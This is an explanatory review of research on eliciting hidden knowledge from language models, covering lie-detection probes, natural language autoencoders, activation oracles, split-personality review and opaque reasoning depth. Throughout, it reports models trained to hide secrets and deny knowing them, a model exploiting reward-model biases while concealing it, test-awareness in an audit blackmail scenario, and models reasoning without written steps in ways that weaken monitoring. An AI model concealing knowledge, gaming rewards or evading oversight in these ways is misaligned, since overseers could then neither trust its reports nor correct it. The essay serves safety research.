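|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements of fact | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' new mixture | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

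All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the brackets test, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect obedience. In ordinary training data, a model that tells the truth is usually also following instructions, so a probe can't easily learn to distinguish truthfulness from obedience. The new mixture separates the two by including questions that the model has been told to answer wrongly.

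This simple change made a large difference, and the new probe scored at least 0.90 on the characters' answers for all three models. But its designers chose its training data to address these particular confusions, and they expect there are others. A probe can do well on several tests and still fail another. For example, on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the brackets test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

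Von Klinski and colleagues' design lets them test whether a probe reads the assistant's beliefs or the current character's. But they kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly, so they can't distinguish the assistant's beliefs from those of a well-informed person.

Role-play also differs from a model hiding something for its own reasons. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need to test detectors for this kind of hiding, because they can seldom be confident that a model is being strategically deceptive. To get better examples, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide information and checked that the models' written reasoning mentioned it. One model, for instance, reasoned that the user was female and chose French word endings to match, but denied knowing the user's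 gender when asked.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. When a prompt had told the model to lie, two types of probe and a detector based on output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to hide something, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the code behind a prominent earlier result from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. Correcting the error lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

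*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) returned to the setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective. It compared two models that gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was true for one and false for the other. Larger probes trained on a much broader collection of falsehoods could nearly always distinguish the lie from the honest denial.

This comes closer than the other designs to separating the two kinds of reporter. A simulator of someone who read only the conversation would fail, because it would have to give the same verdict on both denials. But a simulator of someone who also knew how the two models had been trained would pass. The researchers knew this because they had planted the hidden goals, whereas in the hardest version of the SmartVault, nobody knows about the tampering.

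### MechELK and its 78.3% figure

Most probes show only that a model's activations contain some information. *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also tests whether the information affects the model's answers. According to the abstract, the method identifies latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output is wrong or evasive.

The paper gives no dataset, model or table for this figure. The closest result is a detection rate of 91.4% for Llama 3 8B. Park and colleagues define this as the share of cases of latent knowledge that the method finds, but they don't explain how they independently determined which cases involved latent knowledge. The paper's average accuracies don't match its results either. It gives 84.7% for MechELK and 78.5% for CCS, but the results in its main table average 83.4% and 74.0%.

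A more basic problem is that the method needs the correct answer as an input. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" The method first compares the model's activations when the question is followed by "Canberra" and when it is followed by wrong answers, and picks out internal features that differ. It then keeps the features that, when strengthened, make "Canberra" more likely. Finally, it strengthens those features together and records whether the model answers "Canberra".

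A model that didn't know the capital might also answer "Canberra" after an adjustment chosen for that purpose. An obvious check would be to give the method "Sydney" as the correct answer and see whether it elicited that too, but Park and colleagues report no such test. Their proof that the chosen features show latent knowledge fails because it assumes that if a small adjustment makes the right answer more likely, some larger one will make it the most likely. But an adjustment could raise an answer's probability from 5% to 6% without any larger one ever putting it first.

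The researchers give MechELK the answer it is supposed to elicit, so its results can't show whether it reads the model's knowledge or a person's beliefs. The SmartVault's owner could use it only if they already knew whether the diamond was there.

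## Turning a model's internal knowledge into words

A probe detects only what its designers thought to look for. If nobody thinks of camera tampering, there will be no probe for it. Several newer methods produce sentences instead of a number, and some can reveal facts that nobody asked about.

### Natural language autoencoders

An *autoencoder* compresses something and then tries to rebuild the original from the compressed version. In a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), the compressed version is a short piece of English text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models.

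An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives h, the activations from one layer at one point in a text. They take the place of a word in a prompt that asks for a description, and the verbalizer writes a description z. The *reconstructor* sees only z and has to work out the original activations. Its answer is R(z), and training lowers the average of

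L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the activations and their reconstructions.

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent, but the verbalizer learns by reward because it picks whole words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. In the versions for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activations, and training makes the descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, the last becomes more likely and the first less likely.

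To measure progress, the researchers compare L with L₀, the error from always guessing the average activations:

share explained = 1 − L / L₀

If L₀ is 0.5 and L is 0.15, for example, the share explained is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense when given activations, so the researchers first taught the verbalizer to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Opus a text up to some point and asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The share explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

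One experiment used a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house". The description therefore reflected something the model was using to plan its rhyme.

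This design is close to the most common winning idea in ARC's 2022 contest, which was to reward a reporter for being useful to another model. It needs no true-or-false labels, so the main stage of training doesn't reward descriptions for matching the beliefs of people fooled by the footage. The first stage is less reassuring because it teaches the verbalizer to write what an outside reader of the text would guess. ARC's objection that a description can be informative without being honest also applies here.

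### What good reconstruction leaves open

The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the summaries, the text sometimes became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To check the finished NLAs for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

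The descriptions still contained many false claims. For example, the NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records included the false claim that the passage mentioned a source called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring points in the text were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

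All of these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can read. Claims about the model's thoughts matter most and are much harder to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that if the NLA mentions dogs while the model is reading a baking recipe, we can't strictly call that false, because the activations might contain something about dogs.

Descriptions that mean different things can also earn the same reward, as Lek, Xia and colleagues point out in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026). Suppose h is a single number. One description fits cases where h is −1 or 1, equally often. Another fits cases where h is 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2, equally often. In both cases the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the reward is the same. Lek and colleagues also found that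 standard NLA training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but added more unsupported details.

A description can also omit important information. Suppose the diamond's real location accounts for 0.1% of the variation in the predictor's activations. A description that covers only the footage could still explain 70% of the variation. Even if a description included "the diamond is safe", that statement might reflect the predictor's forecast of what viewers will believe.

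Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to test how much useful information NLAs add in practice. They gave it texts and asked for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. With almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations, taken from four to eight random points in the text, than when it read the text itself. Its activations evidently held information that it couldn't state when asked.

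This is one of the more convincing demonstrations of latent knowledge, because nobody had planted the knowledge. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone. A better reader could therefore replace the NLA here. That wouldn't help if a predictor had worked out something no other reader could.

Longer training didn't always help. All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores rose during the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLAs got worse at revealing a book's period and the unwritten steps behind maths answers, even though reconstruction kept improving. The researchers suggest that these details contributed little to reconstruction, so other details displaced them.

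In another test, a black square marked the correct option in 30 multiple-choice questions, then a wrong option in the last question. When the model got the last question wrong, the NLA's description was scored on whether it showed if the square was the reason. Neither longer training nor any change to the NLA improved this score. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the square.

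### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, partly to check whether the model could tell that it was in a test. A model that can tell might behave better than usual. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer planned to retire it and was having an affair. It didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one NLA description contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

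To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random points from the model's replies in each conversation. They counted a conversation as "aware" if an AI grader found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. In 10 of 16 tests, more than 5% of conversations were aware. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in words. For comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 conversations (4%) from real use of Claude's coding tool.

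Because a single description is enough, small error rates add up. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and the errors were independent, the chance of flagging a conversation would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The comparison with real use therefore matters more than the percentages. Both of the flagged coding conversations were about designing tests, so the measure can respond to a conversation's subject as well as to the model's belief about the conversation. It can also undercount, as in the blackmail scenario, where the model explicitly mentioned being tested more often than the NLA measure detected it, partly because 50 points are a small sample of a long reply.

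The researchers could not check the model's beliefs directly, so they tried to change them. They rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, for example by turning a formal chemistry question into a chatty message from someone in a lab. They also shifted the model's activations towards or away from those produced by a prompt stating that the model was being tested. The measure generally moved in the expected direction.

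*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that none of these checks confirms a *belief*, because the results would have changed in the same way if the NLA were detecting artificial prompts or exam-style formatting. This seems right, since the chatty chemistry question is less like a test but also looks less like one on the page. The measure probably detects something related to testing, which is useful to an auditor, but the experiments don't show that it detects the thought "I am being tested".

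Another experiment comes closer to showing what the model was acting on. A user asked for an odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and shifted the activations to match, as they had with the rhyme. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. However, small changes to the prompt greatly altered the original behaviour, and it didn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

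The same researchers also set up a test with a known answer. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of *reward models*, the models that score answers during training. One was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. An AI agent then had to find out why Haiku behaved oddly.

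Agents with an NLA could find the cause without seeing any of Haiku's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably done. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the biased Haiku, so its weights contained traces of the fictitious study, and it might have drawn partly on them when it named the study. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to uncover the secret, but it makes the result weaker evidence about what was in the activations.

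Bazzani and Mossing avoided this problem when they tested models trained to hide a secret word. They started their NLAs from the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which lacked this training, and the descriptions still often revealed the word. The same approach may work elsewhere, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA built for one model loses little accuracy on lightly retrained versions of it.

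### Asking questions about activations

An NLA might never mention the diamond, so a more direct approach is to train a model to answer questions about activations. The LatentQA dataset, by Pan and colleagues, consists of activations, questions and answers. Each set of activations comes from a conversation in which an earlier instruction determines the answer. For example, a user tells an assistant to construct a paradox involving quantum mechanics and later asks it for a thought-provoking idea. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics.

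Karvonen and colleagues call models with this kind of training *activation oracles*, and found that they answer better if they first practise recovering the surrounding text from activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an oracle as a lightly retrained version of the model under study that takes activations h and a question q and produces an answer a:

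a ~ AO(· | h, q)

The symbol ~ means that the oracle draws its answer from a range of possible answers with different probabilities.

This closely resembles the reporter in the SmartVault example, and it has the same weakness, since people can train it only on questions they can answer. The instruction that determines the answer also tends to be visible in the conversation, so it can get a perfect score by guessing well from the conversation.

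Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Opus 4.6 and found two further problems. Rewording a question could move the scores by around 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently made up answers. When the researchers asked one about the model's reply to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it gave an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers used a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse.

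A question can also suggest a plausible answer. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle can base its answer on the question alone. If an NLA's output mentions Russian without such a cue, that is better evidence of what the model thinks. But an NLA can't be directed at a particular fact, as an oracle can, so the two methods complement each other.

### Models trained to keep a secret

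To compare methods fairly, researchers need models with secrets they can check. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they knew it:

| Model | What it uses but won't reveal | What the auditor had to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Word game, Gemma 2 9B | A word such as "gold", for which it gives hints | The word, in one guess |
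| Hidden instruction, Llama 3.3 70B | An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish | The instruction, in five guesses |
| User's gender, Gemma 2 9B | That the user is female, or in another version male | The gender, in one guess |

The auditor was a smaller language model. It saw one exchange with the secret-keeper, together with whatever a given elicitation method had produced.

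Some methods read the model's activations. One of them, the *logit lens*, takes activations from a middle layer and applies the network's final step, which normally picks the next word. This produces a list of words that the model seems likely to output, based on its processing up to that layer. Other methods were *black-box*, using only the model's input and output text. The most successful of these changed the setting in which the model was writing, so that its training to keep secrets had less effect.

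When users asked ordinary questions, reading the activations helped the auditor in most cases. The same readings from models without the secret didn't help, except with the hidden instruction, which the ordinary Llama model could already partly decode. When users asked for the secret directly, the best black-box methods worked best, with success rates above 90% for the hidden instruction and the user's gender. In the word game, almost nothing worked on direct questions, although combining methods did better.

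Reading the activations worked less well on direct questions because a model can answer "I can't tell you the word" without representing the secret word, "gold". Any method that reads activations therefore has to read them while the model is using the fact, as a predictor would be when it forecasts footage after tampering.

An earlier version of the study made these methods look too good. The training sets for the word game and the gender model were small (300 and 500 examples), and training on them alone biased the activations towards the secret. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by adding at least ten times as many unrelated conversations.

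The black-box results are encouraging for outside auditors, who often have no access to a model's activations. But each model tested could already put its secret into words and had only learned not to, whereas a model that predicts video frames has no existing description of the diamond to reveal.

### A second personality that reviews the first

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a second, honest "persona" through an adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers can switch on and off. The model first answers a user with the adapter off. The researchers then switch it on and insert an instruction to review the answer. The persona writes a review ending in "pass" or "fail", which the researchers remove before the conversation continues.

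Confession training adjusts the same weights that produce the answers, so it could affect those answers. The adapter is off when the model writes its answers, so it can't affect them. The adapter therefore meets the second ELK condition exactly, because when nobody asks a question, the model performs just as it did before.

The training examples come from pairs of prompts. For example, a model might assess an essay once with neutral instructions and once with an instruction not to upset the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw both prompts and the replies, and wrote reviews as if it were the model explaining itself. Dietz and colleagues gave Claude this extra information so that the persona would be less likely to become a human simulator, which imitates someone who has read only the reply.

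They tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit the same kind of fictitious biases as the Haiku model, and to deny it. Half of the replies showed one of these biases and half were clean:

| Reviewer | Biased replies caught | Clean replies passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model, adapter off | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
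| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Honest persona, original activations kept | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The persona often explained which bias the model had used and sometimes named the fictitious Oxford study. Comparing 96% with nearly 0% exaggerates the gain, because a reviewer that denies everything still gets half of the replies right. The improvement over the ordinary Llama, from 72.2% to 96.0%, is a fairer measure and still large, though Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the result from the best of two to four review instructions.

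It is less clear that the persona was reading the model's internal reasoning behind a reply. Unlike the ordinary Llama's weights, the biased model's weights contain the list of biases, so the persona could have used that list to spot unnecessary chocolate in a recipe, whoever wrote it. When the researchers switched the persona on in an empty conversation, it often listed the biases with no reply to review. That is latent knowledge, but it concerns the model's training in general, whereas the vault's owner needs a fact about one particular plan.

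The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. In the best version, the adapter is on while the model rereads the reply, which changes the activations. When the researchers kept the original activations and switched the adapter on only for the review, the average fell to 84.8%. With training examples from the biased model itself, it fell from 96.0% to 87.3%.

The persona generalised across several kinds of misconduct. On a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, it was right 90.6% of the time on types of problem left out of its training, compared with 81.0% for a probe. The main exception was invented statistics, which it detected very badly without specific training. A model may produce a made-up figure without representing it as false, in which case it has no internal knowledge of the error for the persona to reveal.

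### Whether a model can describe its own state

These methods, except the black-box ones, need extra training or access to the model's internals. Asking a model what is going on inside it would be simpler, but a plausible answer might be something the model learned from human writing.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by adding the activations for a known concept to a model's own activations during an unrelated task, then asking the model whether it noticed anything. If the model reports a thought about bread when "bread" appears nowhere in the text, its report must somehow depend on the injected activations. According to Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread'* (2026), Claude Opus detected about one injection in five and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey concludes that models have some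 awareness of their internal states, but calls it "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

A model's report could depend on the injection without being introspection. An injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes", and injecting "bread" makes it more likely to write about bread whatever the question. *Introspection or entropy?* tests the first possibility by checking whether injections also produce more "yes" answers to unrelated factual questions. It concludes that current open models don't meet the conditions for introspection.

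A model's denial that it has some information is poor evidence that the information isn't there. In *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion weights denied that anyone had injected a concept, but the logit lens showed signs that it had detected one. These signs faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, the model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. A general tendency to say "yes" doesn't easily explain this result.

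Researchers also disagree about what should count as introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose that a model introspects only if it can learn about its own state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. A model might infer a high temperature from its own erratic writing, but so could any reader. The models sometimes appeared to introspect under a looser definition but did not meet the stricter one.

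Shiller's *LLM Introspection*, a December 2026 review, reruns the injection experiments on a wide range of models and tests several of these alternative explanations. It calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors account for much of what looked like introspection. The question remains open because outsiders can't run these tests on the strongest models, which are also the most likely to introspect. Shiller argues that researchers who do have access should show that their models are different.

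For now, a model's unaided account of its own state is weak evidence. NLAs and oracles don't depend on it in the same way, because their training rewards them for using activations they receive directly. But they still have to put those activations into words, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn may not always be possible. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

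### When the researchers already know the answer

Researchers plant secrets so that they have a known answer to score against. Knowing the secret also gives them help that an auditor searching for an unknown one would lack. To study the biased Haiku model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from just before its midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model biases. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through, which the researchers used for their general evaluations, mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor without the earlier work could easily have chosen that later layer and missed the cause.

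The auditor in Cywiński and colleagues' study also had help, because it already had the information that the secret was the user's gender and only had to choose between two answers. Someone who doesn't suspect that a model has a secret would first have to think of the question.

Planted secrets such as "gold" and "the user is female" are also ordinary human ideas that are easy to express, so finding them doesn't test whether a method can cope with ontology mismatch. Like the tests of reporters and probes, these tests can't detect a simulator of someone as well informed as the researchers. Bazzani and Mossing's texts don't rely on planted secrets, since Qwen had learned the relevant information in ordinary training, but the answers are still familiar categories that people had already recorded.

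In one case from the audit of Opus 4.6, nobody knew the answer beforehand. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. NLA descriptions mentioned the other language long before the reply began, sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible clue. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This made the researchers suspect faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

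This is better evidence than a planted secret, because the NLA led the researchers to a fact they could confirm independently. They could do so because the faulty examples were in readable files. If an NLA described tampering that worked through physics nobody understands, the vault's owner would have no such record to search.

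## How decomposition is meant to reduce the need for elicitation

A decomposed system writes down its intermediate results as it works, so nobody has to recover them from activations afterwards. Ought's claim depends on how much of the work this record can cover.

### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

*Factored cognition* means breaking sophisticated thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. The person or model doing each task needs little context and doesn't have to understand the overall problem.

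Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes with a computer, a person can look up facts and do some calculations, but can't learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Now suppose the person can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has only 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer arrives at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of the person. In *iterated amplification*, each copy can also hand tasks to 100 copies, and so on. With two layers of copies, there are 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 workers, who together do about 2,500 hours of thinking, although none works for more than 15 minutes. Ought leaves open which tasks would stay out of reach.

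Iterated amplification is also a way to train models. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model M. In the simplest version, developers repeatedly train the model to imitate that procedure:

Mₖ₊₁ ≈ Amp(Mₖ)

Suppose a model, M₀, can judge whether a single medical trial is relevant to a patient. A person who consults it ten times can compare ten trials, and the next model, M₁, learns to make the same comparison in one call. A person who consults M₁ ten times can then cover a hundred trials. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for tasks that are too complicated for people to demonstrate or judge directly, and showed that the method could learn complex behaviour in simple algorithmic settings.

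The training step partly undoes the decomposition, though. Amp(M₀) produces ten answers that anyone can read, but M₁ makes the whole comparison in its activations. The *Overview* describes a version in which Amp(M) also oversees M at intervals during training. Ought's claim is easier to defend for a system that still carries out the steps separately when people use it, but *Iterated Decomposition* predicts that developers will need to compress the steps in this way to keep complex decompositions practical.

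### The iron question, step by step

Ought's iron supplements example shows what the pieces might look like. The subquestions below are Ought's, and the last column is one plausible view of who could check each answer.

| Subquestion | Input | Who can check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of iron, for what benefit, and what would settle the decision? | The person's request | The person asking |
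| Which papers might be relevant? | The clarified question and related search terms | Anyone who can repeat the search |
| Does this study address the question, in people similar to this person? | One paper and the clarified question | The person asking |
| Is it a randomised trial, or a meta-analysis of such trials? | One paper | Anyone who knows the terms |
| Is the risk of bias acceptable, with no glaring critiques? | One paper, any critiques, and the acceptable level of risk | A researcher who knows how trials go wrong |
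| Which studies passed every test? | The answers so far | Anyone, or a simple program |
| What do the remaining studies show together? | Those studies | A doctor or researcher |

If no study passes, the system relaxes the question and searches again.

Someone would have to redo the whole review to check a bare verdict such as "take the supplement". If the system shows its steps, a 60-year-old man with no medical training can notice that a study recruited only pregnant women. The question about bias still takes an expert, but the system can split it into smaller questions, such as whether the trial used a placebo and how many people stopped taking their pills. The designer can plan these splits in advance, or the system can make them as it goes, since deciding how to split a task is itself a subtask.

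Ought admits that this process is far from great. It is also easier to check that a listed paper is relevant than to check that the list is complete.

### What Ought's programs achieved

*Iterated Decomposition*, which came out in 2023, reports how Ought had tried this in practice, mostly with a language model called text-davinci-002. The developers started with a simple two-step program, in which one model picked out the most relevant paragraph of a paper and another answered from it. They ran the program on papers with known answers, read the intermediate results to find out which step had failed, improved that step and tried again. The table gives the accuracy on papers they had held back for testing:

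| Task | Number of test items | Simple program | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What the placebo was | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments a paper reports | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups each trial compared | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well participants kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

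The readable steps helped the developers diagnose problems. The simple program missed a placebo in 14 trials, and in every case the first step had failed to find the passage that stated it most clearly. The developers addressed this by asking about each paragraph separately and combining the answers. They had also built a more elaborate procedure that identified the groups in each trial and judged whether any had received a placebo, but they could see from the record of the program's steps that this part contributed almost nothing.

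The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. A plain search for words like "placebo" and "open-label" got 94% on the first task but only 10% on the second. On the last four tasks, between a quarter and a half of the improvement came from adding worked examples to the prompts, without splitting the tasks further. Ought's decompositions helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long documents, which today's models handle better. The results show that a system with readable steps could beat simpler ones on real work, but they don't measure how much knowledge the models left out of their answers.

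Earlier experiments by EleutherAI compared answers with and without written steps more directly, using GPT-3 and nested arithmetic such as "(2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9". At the lowest level of nesting, GPT-3 got 66% right when it wrote out each step and 15% when it answered at once. At the third level, the scores fell to 17% and 2%, because one wrong step was enough to make the answer wrong. Writing out steps made almost no difference on a set of harder word problems, where both methods scored close to the 20% expected from guessing. EleutherAI suspects that the steps themselves still required leaps too big for the model.

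*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gives a cleaner example with newer models, including GPT-4o. The researchers trained four models on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two of them. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and answered the combined questions well when they wrote out the intermediate answer, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

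### The argument in four premises

Better answers are a side benefit, because the claim about elicitation is that decomposition leaves less hidden. Ought states that claim in a sentence and doesn't spell out the argument, but it seems to need four premises:

1. What a model can hide depends on how much opaque computation it does and how much unreadable state it keeps.
2. Decomposition reduces both.
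3. The written steps carry the reasoning that the system used.
4. Decomposed systems can do the work competitively.

*Opaque computation* is work a model does in its activations without leaving a record people can read. *Unreadable state* is anything the model carries forward in a form people can't read, such as stored activations. If all four premises are true, developers can reduce both with little downside, which leaves less hidden information to elicit.

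The argument would fail if the written steps were plausible but unrelated to how the model got its answer, or if splitting a task reduced the model's ability too much. Even if the steps were perfectly accurate and the model lost no ability, the argument would still depend on the claims about opaque computation and unreadable state.

### How far a model can reason without writing

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes one *forward pass*, a single run through all the network's layers. Nearly all leading language models are *transformers*, in which results from late layers can reach the early layers only through the generated tokens. A chain of reasoning too long for one forward pass must therefore leave some trace in the text.

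In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this with *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of simple operations between points where people can read the result. Operations that can happen at the same time count only once. For example, adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two totals.

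One worked example is a tiny network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies its rule, which takes 2 operations. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies its rule (1), which takes 4. The output multiplies and adds, which takes 3, so the total depth is 9. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the same method gives a depth of at most 11,662.

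Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations per token in each layer, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. With invented values of 100 layers, 8,192 activations and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Making the text a thousand times longer would add only about 1,000 to the depth.

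A depth of several thousand sounds like a lot of room for hidden reasoning, but much of it goes on basic arithmetic inside the network. To find out how much reasoning fits, Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) gives models questions that they must answer immediately. One example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to work out that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of questions with two such steps right and 34% of those with three. With four steps, every model was at or near chance. The much older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9% on two and three steps. (Users can't turn off Gemini's written reasoning, so Greenblatt counted any answer that came with it as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.)

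Gemini's scores depended on adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. Without them, it got only 46% and 18%. The numbers contain no information about the question, but they give the model more places to do calculations in parallel. EleutherAI had tried something similar on GPT-3 with blank spaces, and it hadn't helped. A newer model can evidently use meaningless text to do reasoning it doesn't write down, so the amount of text is a poor guide to how much of the reasoning it shows.

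The strongest models can now solve much harder maths problems without writing out their steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written steps that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier solved problems that take those students about 6 minutes.

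Greater depth may explain part of this. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. Training matters as well. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models better at predicting text after their initial training are also better at reasoning without written steps, and that some changes to the architecture also improve this kind of reasoning.

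The first premise therefore holds for the longest chains of reasoning, because a model's architecture limits how many steps it can run through in its activations. Below that limit, how much reasoning it can hide also depends on how well training has taught it to use the available capacity. A developer who measures only depth would miss gains in hidden reasoning that come from training.

### One call or twelve

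Suppose a task takes twelve inferences, each of which depends on the one before. A system could make all twelve in one call to a model that answers immediately, or make one inference per call and write down each result.

| | One call | Twelve calls |
|---|---|---|
| Inferences in total | 12 | 12 |
| Longest run of inferences without a written result | 12 | 1 |
| Results that a person can read | 1 | 12 |
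| Forward passes, if each answer is one token | 1 | 12 |

Decomposing the task increases the total amount of opaque computation, because every inference still happens in activations and there are now twelve forward passes. But it shortens the longest stretch of computation between readable results. Ought's talk of limiting the amount of "black-box compute" makes sense only if it refers to the amount in each such stretch.

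A model that writes out its reasoning in a single call already gets much of this benefit. Sheffield and colleagues point out that when such a model reasons in ordinary language, the whole run has the same opaque depth as one forward pass. This remains true if the model saves written notes or exchanges messages with other models. By this measure, twelve separate calls are no better than one call that writes out twelve steps.

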